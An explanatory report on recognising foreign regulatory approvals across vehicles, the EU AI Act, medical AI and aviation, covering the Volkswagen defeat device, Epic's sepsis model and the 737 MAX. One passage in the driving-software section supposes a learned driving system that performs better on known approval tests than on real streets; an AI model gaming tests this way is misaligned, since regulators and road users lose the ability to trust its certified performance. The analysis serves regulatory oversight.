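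None of this established that the two sets of cars are equivalent. The uncertainty was large. In American front and side crashes, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.1 points in favour of European cars to 2.7 points in favour of American ones. An interval that includes zero does not prove equal safety, since a small or noisy study will nearly always produce one. Flannagan and colleagues therefore used a method from generic medicines, where a company must show that its product falls within a set margin of the original. They calculated the probability that the true difference lay within an illustrative margin of two percentage points. For front and side crashes, the probability was 59% with American crashes and 39% with European ones. For rollovers, it was 17% and 25%.

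Even the 59% figure is generous, because the margin is wide relative to the risk. With a baseline risk of 3.5%, a margin of two percentage points would count a car as equivalent when its risk was over 50% higher. The researchers called their margin arbitrary and said that negotiators would have to set the real one.

The study also can't show that the regulations caused the differences. Buyers in one region may choose safer cars than the law requires, and consumer crash ratings also influence designs. The team had too little data to study injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. An association of carmakers paid for the work, but the results did not prove the equivalence that mutual recognition would need.

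Campaigners have used the study selectively too. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, said in *TTIP and Vehicle Safety* that a typical European car on American roads is 33% safer than a typical American one in common front and side crashes. That is roughly the study's central estimate, but ETSC left out the uncertainty around it. The study also estimated that European cars are much less safe than American ones in rollovers.

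### The Volkswagen diesel case

Countries that share a rule do not have to decide whether their rules are equivalent, but they still depend on whoever applies it. Volkswagen exploited this dependence for years by fitting its diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted many times more nitrogen oxides than in the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including some 8.5 million in Europe.

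Authorities in Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom had approved the group's cars for the European market. EU law, much like the 1958 Agreement, requires member states to recognise each other's approvals, so the other countries had to admit the cars. They had little reason to test them again, and many officials thought the authority that had granted the approval should deal with any problem.

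Repeating the official test probably would not have helped the authorities, who needed a different one. The European test was a fixed routine of about 20 minutes on rollers in a laboratory, and the software could detect such routines from signs like the position of the steering wheel. The car could therefore have passed the same test in all 27 countries. The EU's research centre had found in 2011 that diesel cars exceeded emissions limits on real roads, but nobody followed up the finding by looking for a defeat device.

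The discovery came from the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. California's air regulator investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the device.

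This case only partly supports independent approval over recognition. American emissions law, unlike American vehicle safety law, requires a government certificate before sale, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had issued certificates for these cars. Two separate approval systems missed the same deception because both relied on tests the manufacturer knew in advance. However, the American regulator was free to pursue the road results without deferring to a German certificate.

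In early 2016 Germany called for a stronger approval procedure at the UN as well. Its representative at WP.29 cited "recent incidents of non-compliant vehicles and approvals", according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. But Germany had to follow the EU's majority decision to support the revised 1958 Agreement as drafted.

The EU then rewrote its system in Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. The European Commission now audits national approval authorities, can test cars itself, and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. Member states must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, so a country with 2.8 million registrations has to test 70. Authorities and technical services can also demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms. The EU separately added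 an emissions test on public roads, which is much harder for software to recognise than a laboratory test.

Manufacturers can still choose which country's authority to apply to, and authorities charge for the work. An authority with a reputation for being difficult may therefore lose business to other authorities. Audits and market checks reduce the pressure to be lenient but don't remove it. A receiving authority should check how the granting authority earns its money and how often it has refused or withdrawn an approval.

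### The EU-US statement of 2025

Europe and the United States took up recognition again as part of a tariff deal. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the two sides said that for automobiles they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". Digital Journal reported that the text is non-binding.

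Accepting another country's standards is a bigger step than accepting its approvals. Members of the 1958 Agreement recognise a certificate that a government issued under a rule they share. If the EU accepted American standards, it would admit cars built to rules it had not agreed to, and it would rely on the manufacturer's own declaration that the cars met them.

ETSC objected on the day of publication. Its director, Antonio Avenoso, said in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) that the EU had "waved the white flag on road safety". A week later, ETSC's *EU-US trade deal* (2025) listed technologies that European law requires but American rules do not systematically mandate, including automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit. In *European Commission reneges on road safety promises* (2025),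 the European Cyclists' Federation called the statement "a complete reversal" of an earlier promise to campaigners.

Much of the argument has been about large American pick-up trucks, which already enter Europe through individual vehicle approval, a route intended for unusual or low-volume vehicles. About 7,000 American pick-ups and SUVs entered this way in 2024, according to Dealerfloor's *Safety rules endangering presence of US bakkies in Europe*. The campaign group Transport & Environment, in *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives*, attributed 69% of the approvals for Ram pick-ups to German bodies and 30% to Dutch ones. It considers these approvals an abuse of the route. The concentration may partly reflect where importers are based, but it also shows that two countries' decisions can determine which vehicles are driven across Europe.

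The Commission has replied that mutual recognition is not yet in place. When American carmakers complained in December 2025 that planned changes to individual approval would contradict the joint statement, a spokesperson told WardsAuto that the statement contained "commitments to work towards mutual recognition" and that the EU would change its approval rules once the two sides had agreed on recognition. This reading is narrower than the campaigners' and probably more accurate, since the statement expresses an intention but contains no procedure for carrying it out.

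The tariff part of the deal has moved much faster. EU governments gave final approval to the tariff laws on 25 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). In August the United States pressed the EU to keep its promises on other trade barriers, especially supply-chain laws, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). As of early December, the two sides have published no agreement to implement recognition of car standards.

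American and European vehicle rules are moving further apart. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) contrasted the American proposal with a new European requirement for a camera that watches the driver. *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that in November committees of the European Parliament backed further safety equipment for cars and vans, including a system that detects a child left inside. Each new requirement on one side makes it harder to argue that the other side's cars are equivalent.

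### From headlamps to driving software

The 1958 Agreement works well for a product like a headlamp. Engineers know what a headlamp has to do and can measure most of it in a laboratory. A lamp that passes in the Netherlands will give the same light in Japan. The important local difference is which side of the road people drive on, since a dipped beam made for one side dazzles oncoming drivers on the other. The rules explicitly cover this. An authority that doubts a result can buy a lamp and measure it again.

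Driving software lacks most of these advantages because its performance depends on local conditions. An authority can choose the worst variant of a headlamp from the designs, but nobody can tell by inspection which street would be worst for a learned driving system.

The Volkswagen engineers had to write software that recognised a test. A system that learns from data could develop a similar fault without anyone intending it, if its developer trains it heavily on the scenarios that regulators use. It would then perform better in the approval tests than on ordinary streets. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and varying the others, but it has limited room to do so under a treaty that guarantees every manufacturer the same published test.

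Production checks also lose much of their value for software. Their main purpose is to catch physical parts that differ from the first one made, whereas copies of software are identical and the danger comes from updates. Under the 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer must report any change to the details recorded in its approval, and the granting authority alone decides whether the change needs new tests. If the authority thinks an appreciable loss of safety is unlikely and the type still complies, it can revise the paperwork without new tests. That is sensible when a supplier changes the plastic in a lamp housing, but the effect of retraining a driving system is much harder to judge, and every country that recognises the approval depends on the authority's decision.

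The timetable is also too slow for frequently updated software. A developer that releases monthly updates could issue 36 versions between one three-yearly production review and the next, and three more while a granting authority waits for it to correct a fault. WP.29 has responded with a separate rule on software updates, UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to have an audited process for judging whether an update affects an approved system. The receiving authority must therefore trust the manufacturer's process as well as a test result, and decades of recognising approvals for headlamps and brakes provide little evidence about how well that works.

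A receiving authority has good grounds to recognise foreign approvals for a robotaxi's lamps, tyres and seat belts, because the tests are settled and anyone can repeat them. It should still require local tests of each release of the driving software.

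## Mutual recognition agreements and the EU AI Act

Members of the 1958 Agreement can recognise each other's approvals because they test against the same rules. Europe and the United States share few product rules, so in the 1990s they tried a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Each side keeps its own rules and lets the other side's laboratories test against them. A manufacturer in Ohio can ship a radio to Rotterdam without a second test once a local laboratory has checked it against European requirements. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, provides for agreements of the same kind.

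### Recognising the assessor or the rules

In the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), the European Community and the United States promised to accept results from each other's listed test bodies. This did not commit them to accept each other's standards, or to treat them as equivalent, unless a particular annex provided for it. A European laboratory working under the agreement therefore has to know and apply the American rules.

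Other agreements recognise the rules themselves. Under an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, shops in either country may generally sell any goods that are legal to sell in the other. The EU and the United States made a similar agreement for ships' safety equipment in 2004, because both already applied the standards of the International Maritime Organization. Manufacturers gain more from such agreements because they can design to one set of rules. But regulators first have to agree that the two sets of rules protect people equally well, which Flannagan and colleagues could not establish for European and American cars.

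Recognition of equivalent rules can also lapse. The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's rules on medical devices until May 2021, when a new EU regulation took effect before the two sides had updated their agreement. Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market, although their devices were as safe as before.

### How the 1998 agreement works

Each government names designating authorities, which choose the laboratories and certification bodies. In the United States, the main designating authority is the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government then proposes a laboratory to the other side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the other side contests the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, the laboratory stays off the list, and its government can propose it again after a check.

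Most annexes also set a transition period before recognition takes effect: 18 months for pleasure boats, two years for telecommunications equipment and three years for medicines and medical devices. Regulators use this time to find out how good the other side's assessors are. In telecommunications, they had to evaluate real test reports from the other side and answer each applicant within six weeks. The plan for medical devices included joint training and observed inspections.

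A joint committee runs the agreement. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so either side can keep a laboratory off the list. Either side can also challenge a laboratory already on the list by giving its reasons in writing, and the laboratory can reply. If the specialist committee for the sector doesn't settle the dispute within ten days, the dispute goes to the joint committee. If that committee reaches no decision within another ten days, the challenging side can insist on suspension. The challenging side's regulators normally continue to accept results that the laboratory produced before the suspension.

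The agreement also handles two problems better than the 1958 Agreement does. A regulator may immediately ban or recall a product that could endanger people in its territory, even if the product meets every rule, but it must tell the other side within 15 days. If the EU agrees to accept test results from a third country, the United States does not have to accept them, which prevents long chains of reliance.

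### Which annexes worked

The two areas where mutual recognition succeeded were telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether a device's electrical noise disturbs other equipment. Both depend on measurements that any well-equipped laboratory can make, and a transmitter that strays off its frequency in the United States will also do so in Europe.

Even these annexes were slow to start, because the negotiators had tied them to the electrical safety annex. They could begin full operation only after a representative number of laboratories had been accepted under it. The United States would list European laboratories for electrical safety only once the other two annexes were operating. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, the committee amended both annexes in its first decision,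 amended their transitional arrangements in its second, and listed laboratories under them in its third.

The electrical safety annex stalled, probably because its terms were lopsided. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an approved laboratory to certify many electrical products used at work. Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European governments for on-site reviews of European laboratories seeking approval, a check it was used to making itself. In Europe, American laboratories' reports had a role under the annex only when someone challenged a product, so those laboratories gained little.

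The medical device annex stalled too, and it required more of assessors. During the transition, a European body had to submit enough adequate reports to show that it could apply American rules as well as the FDA. It could then inspect manufacturers of any device, but review only a limited list of products. The list included breathing mouthpieces, oxygen tents and dental mercury, and excluded the riskiest class of device. This was probably too little business to justify training reviewers in a foreign system.

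Electrical safety tests measure physical properties, as radio tests do, so ease of measurement can't fully explain which annexes worked. A regulator that gives up a check also needs a reason to want the arrangement.

### How recognition of drug-factory inspections took effect

The annex on medicines covered inspections that check whether drug factories keep their production under control. Government inspectors do this work, so each side had to decide whether the other's inspection system was equivalent to its own. Two systems counted as equivalent if an inspection report from one gave the other enough information to judge whether a factory met the requirements, even if their procedures differed.

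GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a 1999 report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the FDA's rough estimate of what it would need for the transition and the first year of operation: about $10 million, including some 125 full-time staff. The estimate was rough because the FDA did not track the hours its staff spent on the agreement. The annex never took full effect in its original form.

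A 2012 American law revived the idea by allowing the FDA to recognise foreign inspections that met US requirements. From 2014, FDA experts travelled to Europe to watch EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states. According to Abram and Abdoo in *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, the auditors used 78 indicators, and FDA staff also watched each inspectorate inspect a factory. The FDA checked each country's safeguards against conflicts of interest and arranged for the exchange of confidential reports.

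The EU recognised the FDA in June 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the FDA recognised the first group of member states, including France, Italy and Spain, in November 2017, Germany in June 2019 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019. Recognition for human medicines was complete 21 years after the original agreement. The FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines only in May 2026, and human vaccines are still outside the arrangement.

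Recognition is sometimes partial. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency accepts Malta's inspections for human medicines, except sterile or biological products. It accepts Slovakia's inspections only for chemically synthesised ingredients of oral medicines made in factories dedicated to a single product. The US and the EU also keep the right to carry out their own inspections of any factory at any time.

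The early savings were modest. Abdoo (2019) reported in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing European reports. European inspectors had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. The FDA cut its routine EU inspections by 25% in 2019, according to its annual quality report as quoted in the trade news item *MRA*. Since July 2019, importers have also not had to retest human medicines from the United States on arrival if the manufacturer did the tests there and certified each batch.

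GAO found in 2024 that the FDA's inspections in Germany had fallen by 71%, from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023. The pandemic and a shortage of investigators reduced the FDA's foreign inspections by 36% overall in the same period, so recognition explains only part of the German decline.

India and China's share of the FDA's foreign inspections barely changed between 2019 and 2023, rising from 48% to 49% by GAO's count. FDA officials nevertheless told GAO that relying on European reports had increased the share of foreign trips that went to the two countries. Those trips are harder on investigators, many of whom were already leaving their jobs. Relying on European reports was supposed to free inspectors from visiting good European factories so they could visit riskier ones elsewhere, but the FDA made fewer visits to India and China in 2023 than in 2019.

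### Trade is easier to measure than safety

The number of cancelled inspections measures how much work regulators saved, but not how well patients were protected from bad medicines. The National Academies' *To Improve Public Health, Medicine Regulators Worldwide Should Collaborate*, which summarises a review the FDA requested, reports that most recognition arrangements do not explicitly call for any evaluation of public health benefits, and that data on their successes and problems are lacking.

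Research on MRAs for other products has concentrated on trade and cost. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD paper by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), surveys agreements among selected OECD countries and reviews the recognition clauses in trade agreements. Its case studies are the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and the 1998 EU-US agreement. Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo (2008) found that MRAs increase trade between their members. If an agreement covers only goods that originate in its member countries, some of that increase comes at the expense of countries outside it.

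More trade suggests that an agreement has made it cheaper to sell abroad, but it does not show whether the products are as safe as before, because trade would also grow if foreign laboratories were lax. To check safety, researchers could compare recall rates for products that foreign laboratories tested with rates for similar products that domestic ones tested. Governments negotiating an agreement on AI should arrange to collect such data from the start, because they are difficult to reconstruct later.

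### What Article 39 of the AI Act allows

Some products need approval from a notified body before they go on sale in the EU. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU government has designated to assess products. *Article 39* of the AI Act (not the Article 39 of EU vehicle law that Tesla has used) lets bodies outside the EU do this work if the EU has an agreement with their home country and they either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

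This arrangement recognizes the assessor, as the 1998 agreement does. A laboratory in Seoul could test a system for the European market, but it would test against European rules, and a Korean approval would still have no effect in the EU. Under Recital 127 of the Act, the Commission should pursue such agreements.

Few AI systems need a notified body at all, so few would need a foreign one. The Act places its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed the dates and some of the procedures.

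| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider if it follows harmonised standards, otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
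| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Dates set under sector law |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that a company can follow to show that it complies with EU law. If a product law already lets a manufacturer follow such standards instead of hiring a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds AI to the product. To use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or official specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

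Article 39 does not help a robotaxi company, because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles. It also does not help developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because the Act's rules for these models don't rely on notified bodies. The best candidates for an agreement are therefore medical devices and biometric systems.

An existing mutual recognition agreement is not enough unless it covers the AI Act. The 1998 EU-US agreement has annexes for boats and radios but none for AI. The two sides could add one by exchanging letters, and it would enter into force 30 days later. Experience with drug-factory audits suggests that building enough trust to use it would take years.

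Some digital trade agreements mention AI but commit their parties to much less. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI. This commitment does not require any of them to accept another country's test of an AI system.

### Would an agreement on AI work?

The telecommunications annex succeeded with settled tests and laboratories experienced in running them, neither of which AI has yet. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements from August 2026 largely because the standards were late, and by early 2026 its governments had designated few notified bodies under the Act. A foreign regulator would find it hard to judge whether its laboratories matched European ones with so few available for comparison.

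The AI Act makes partial recognition easier. The EU now designates notified bodies using codes for the type of product or use and for the underlying technology. An agreement could therefore recognise a foreign laboratory only for biometric systems, much as the FDA recognises Slovakia only for a narrow class of ingredients. A sensible first step would be to recognise a few laboratories and have European assessors repeat a sample of their work.

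Using a foreign assessor answers one of the four questions about transfer well, because the laboratory measures what the receiving authority asks it to measure. It doesn't guarantee that the conditions of use are the same. A laboratory in Osaka could follow every European rule and still overestimate how well a face recognition system would work in Lyon, if most of its test photographs showed Japanese faces. Radio tests don't have this problem. An agreement on AI should therefore specify the test data as well as the test method, or require a small bridging study in Europe.

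### Accepting the CE mark without an agreement

A country can also recognise foreign assessments unilaterally. Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU rules. After leaving the EU, Britain planned to require its own mark, but in 2023 the government announced that it would accept the CE mark indefinitely for many products, including toys, machinery and radio equipment. It put this into law in 2024. The EU did not reciprocate, and their 2020 trade agreement does not allow British bodies to certify products for the EU market.

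Unilateral recognition is quick, and the country that grants it can withdraw it without negotiating. But Britain has no joint committee where it can contest a European laboratory's competence, and it has no vote when the EU changes the rules. It can still remove a dangerous product from sale, but it may have to identify the danger itself.

The 2024 law covers named product rules, and the AI Act is not among them. If Britain extended its policy to AI, the value of the CE mark would depend on who had assessed the system. A notified body will often have assessed a diagnostic program that carries the mark, whereas the mark on recruitment software will mean only that the provider checked its own work. A receiving authority that wants independent evidence should ask for the notified body's certificate and, if there is none, give the CE mark no more weight than an American carmaker's declaration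 that its own car complies.

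## Foreign approvals in medicine and aviation

A notified body's certificate shows that an independent organization has examined a diagnostic program, but not that the program will be as accurate on patients in another country, or even in another hospital nearby. Researchers have tested medical AI in new places for years, so regulators have direct evidence on whether accuracy carries over.

### Does medical AI stay accurate in new hospitals?

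In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition programs to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

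| Trained on X-rays from | New X-rays from the training source(s) | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The programs trained at a single hospital were clearly less accurate at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to establish that accuracy held up there.

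Within either hospital, the program trained on both sources was about as good as one trained there alone, so its much higher overall score of 0.931 is misleading. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH, and a similar program could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861.

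Zech and colleagues checked this explanation with artificial training sets. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the program did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the program improved on X-rays from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A regulator that receives one accuracy figure for several foreign hospitals should therefore ask for each hospital's figure separately.

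In the best-known case, Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Scores in outside tests have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that the model treated an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although doctors who order them often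 already suspect an infection.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model performed better than the first at all four American health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 patient visits. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide.

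However, each health system had tuned the new model on its own past patients before using it, so the four were running somewhat different models. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. Their results suggest that newer models can work well in new places if hospitals adjust them, but don't show that one fixed product would. All four health systems are also in the United States, so a regulator elsewhere would still need a local test.

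Accuracy figures also depend on which cases the researchers leave out. The 2026 study followed Epic's recommendation to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

While Google waited for FDA approval of a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, it used the program in Thailand under a European CE mark, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. The program had already done well on Thai patients in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), which compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, but only on photographs clear enough to grade.

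For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the program in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. During the first six months, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms not dark enough. The nurses had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening.

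The program's accuracy carried over to Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 patients, reported that it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, with a specialist checking every image as a precaution. But the photographs, rooms and internet connections in ordinary clinics differed from those in the tests. A receiving authority should test the whole service where people will use it, and count the cases the software rejects.

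### What the FDA accepts from abroad

The FDA can approve a drug or a high-risk medical device on foreign data alone under three conditions. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, the researchers must have recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to confirm that the data are valid, by inspecting the trial site if it thinks that necessary. For device studies abroad, the agency also requires good clinical practice, including informed consent and review by an ethics committee.

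Two cancer drugs developed in China show how much judgement the first condition involves. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent applied for FDA approval of sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial run entirely in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do more trials, and the agency rejected the drug the next month. The trial's patients did not reflect the diversity of American patients, and it had compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, which was no longer the usual American treatment. In 2023, however, the FDA approved toripalimab for a cancer of the upper throat, although its main trials took place in Asia. That cancer is rare in the United States, and the FDA had not previously approved any drug specifically for it.

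The FDA had reason to demand more evidence for sintilimab, because American patients already had good alternatives and lost little by waiting. A regulator could reasonably treat AI the same way, accepting foreign results for an eye-screening program in a region with no specialists but requiring a local study where the program would replace doctors who already do the job well.

The FDA relies on foreign auditors to check factories and software companies through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which it runs with Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan. The auditors examine a manufacturer's quality system every year, including how the company controls design changes and handles complaints. If they find fraud or a threat to public health, they must tell the regulators within five working days. Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the audit in place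 of its own routine inspections but can still inspect a company if it suspects a problem.

The audit covers the company, and regulators still decide whether to approve each product. A developer could have an excellent complaints procedure and still sell a pneumonia program that had mostly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

### Britain's route for devices approved elsewhere

Britain plans to rely on foreign approvals of medical devices. Under draft regulations, a device authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States could obtain a Certificate of International Reliance and go on sale in Great Britain without the domestic UKCA mark, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*.

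The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would decide how much checking each type of device needs. The routes appear in MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). For the simplest devices, the manufacturer would only have to declare that it has a suitable quality system. For most others, an approved body (the British equivalent of a notified body) would do these checks:

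- confirm the foreign authorisation, the device's British risk class and the British requirements;
- review the plan for monitoring the device after sale;
- review safety data from the last five years of use, where they exist.

Software would face more scrutiny, and even low-risk software would need a review to use the route. The manufacturer would also be legally required to show the approved body that no difference between the foreign country and Britain makes the software less safe or effective. Given Zech and colleagues' results, the approved body should not accept a written argument that British patients resemble American ones. It would learn much more if the manufacturer ran the program on a few thousand stored scans from several British hospitals, which would be fairly cheap.

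The approved body would also check any predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that the manufacturer could then make those updates without a full new certification. This is a practical way to handle changing software, but reviewers would have to judge versions that don't exist yet.

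The government first planned to exclude software cleared through the American 510(k) route, but Rory Trust reports in *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* that it reversed that decision. A 510(k) applicant shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Most American medical AI has reached the market this way, so the exclusion would have made the British reliance route almost useless for AI. Under the draft, approved bodies would check whether the claimed equivalence also satisfies British rules.

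The draft also excludes any device that gained its foreign approval through reliance, which prevents long chains.

The reliance route is not open yet. In March, the MHRA planned to put the regulations before Parliament in the third quarter of 2026 (MHRA, 2026). Latham & Watkins expected Parliament to adopt them in December 2026, with most of the rules taking effect in June 2027 and the reliance route following in 2028.

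European devices will probably enter the British market more easily. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced a plan to indefinitely accept devices that meet current EU rules, with no British review before sale. Ross Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026) noted that this effectively ends an earlier plan to require a separate British mark by 2030. The change still needs legislation. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reported that 608 of the 1,056 respondents to the consultation supported indefinite recognition for all the devices covered, while 335 opposed it. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied were against it.

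The MHRA has a strong practical argument for accepting CE-marked devices, since they make up more than 90% of the devices registered for use in Great Britain and refusing them could cause shortages. But the two plans are hard to reconcile. The maker of an American diagnostic program would have to show that differences between the countries are harmless, but could often skip that step if the same program had a CE mark. European patients are not obviously more like British patients than American patients are in the ways that affect a scanner program.

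Manufacturers of CE-marked devices would still have to register them and monitor their safety in Britain. MHRA (2025) also wants to focus its domestic approval route on products new to the world market, including AI. That would be a good use of its reviewers, provided someone also monitors how the imported programs perform.

### How one aviation authority validates another's aircraft

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft that meet international minimum standards. An Ethiopian airliner can therefore land in Rome without first passing an Italian inspection. But before a European airline can register a new American model, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve the design.

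EASA doesn't repeat all the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It validates the American type certificate, broadly as follows:

1. The FAA examines the design against American rules and issues a type certificate.
2. The manufacturer applies to EASA through the FAA and briefs European engineers on the design.
3. EASA chooses the parts it will examine itself, mainly new technology, unusual uses of existing technology and points on which European rules differ.
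4. It accepts the FAA's findings on the rest.
5. It issues its own certificate and can add conditions.

This saves years of duplicated testing. But EASA can choose well only if the manufacturer and the FAA tell it what is new and what could go wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as an updated version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. EASA and other authorities validated that approval and relied on American findings for most of the aircraft, including a new software function called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down.

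One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety problems.

China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019, when the FAA still considered it airworthy. EASA grounded it on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Investigators had not yet established the cause of the second crash when China acted, but two new aircraft of the model had crashed abroad shortly after take-off within five months, and Chinese officials rightly took that as sufficient warning.

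The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine its own work. The review team had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. The team's findings are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

The team found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some work to industry, and the team did not object to this in itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. EASA therefore relied largely on Boeing's judgement of MCAS when it relied on the FAA's.

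Boeing also changed MCAS during development. Engineers designed it for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it was much more aggressive. The team found that the safety documents had not kept up with these changes. Because MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of it either. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react at once if the controls became heavy, but the crews in the two crashes did not react as expected.

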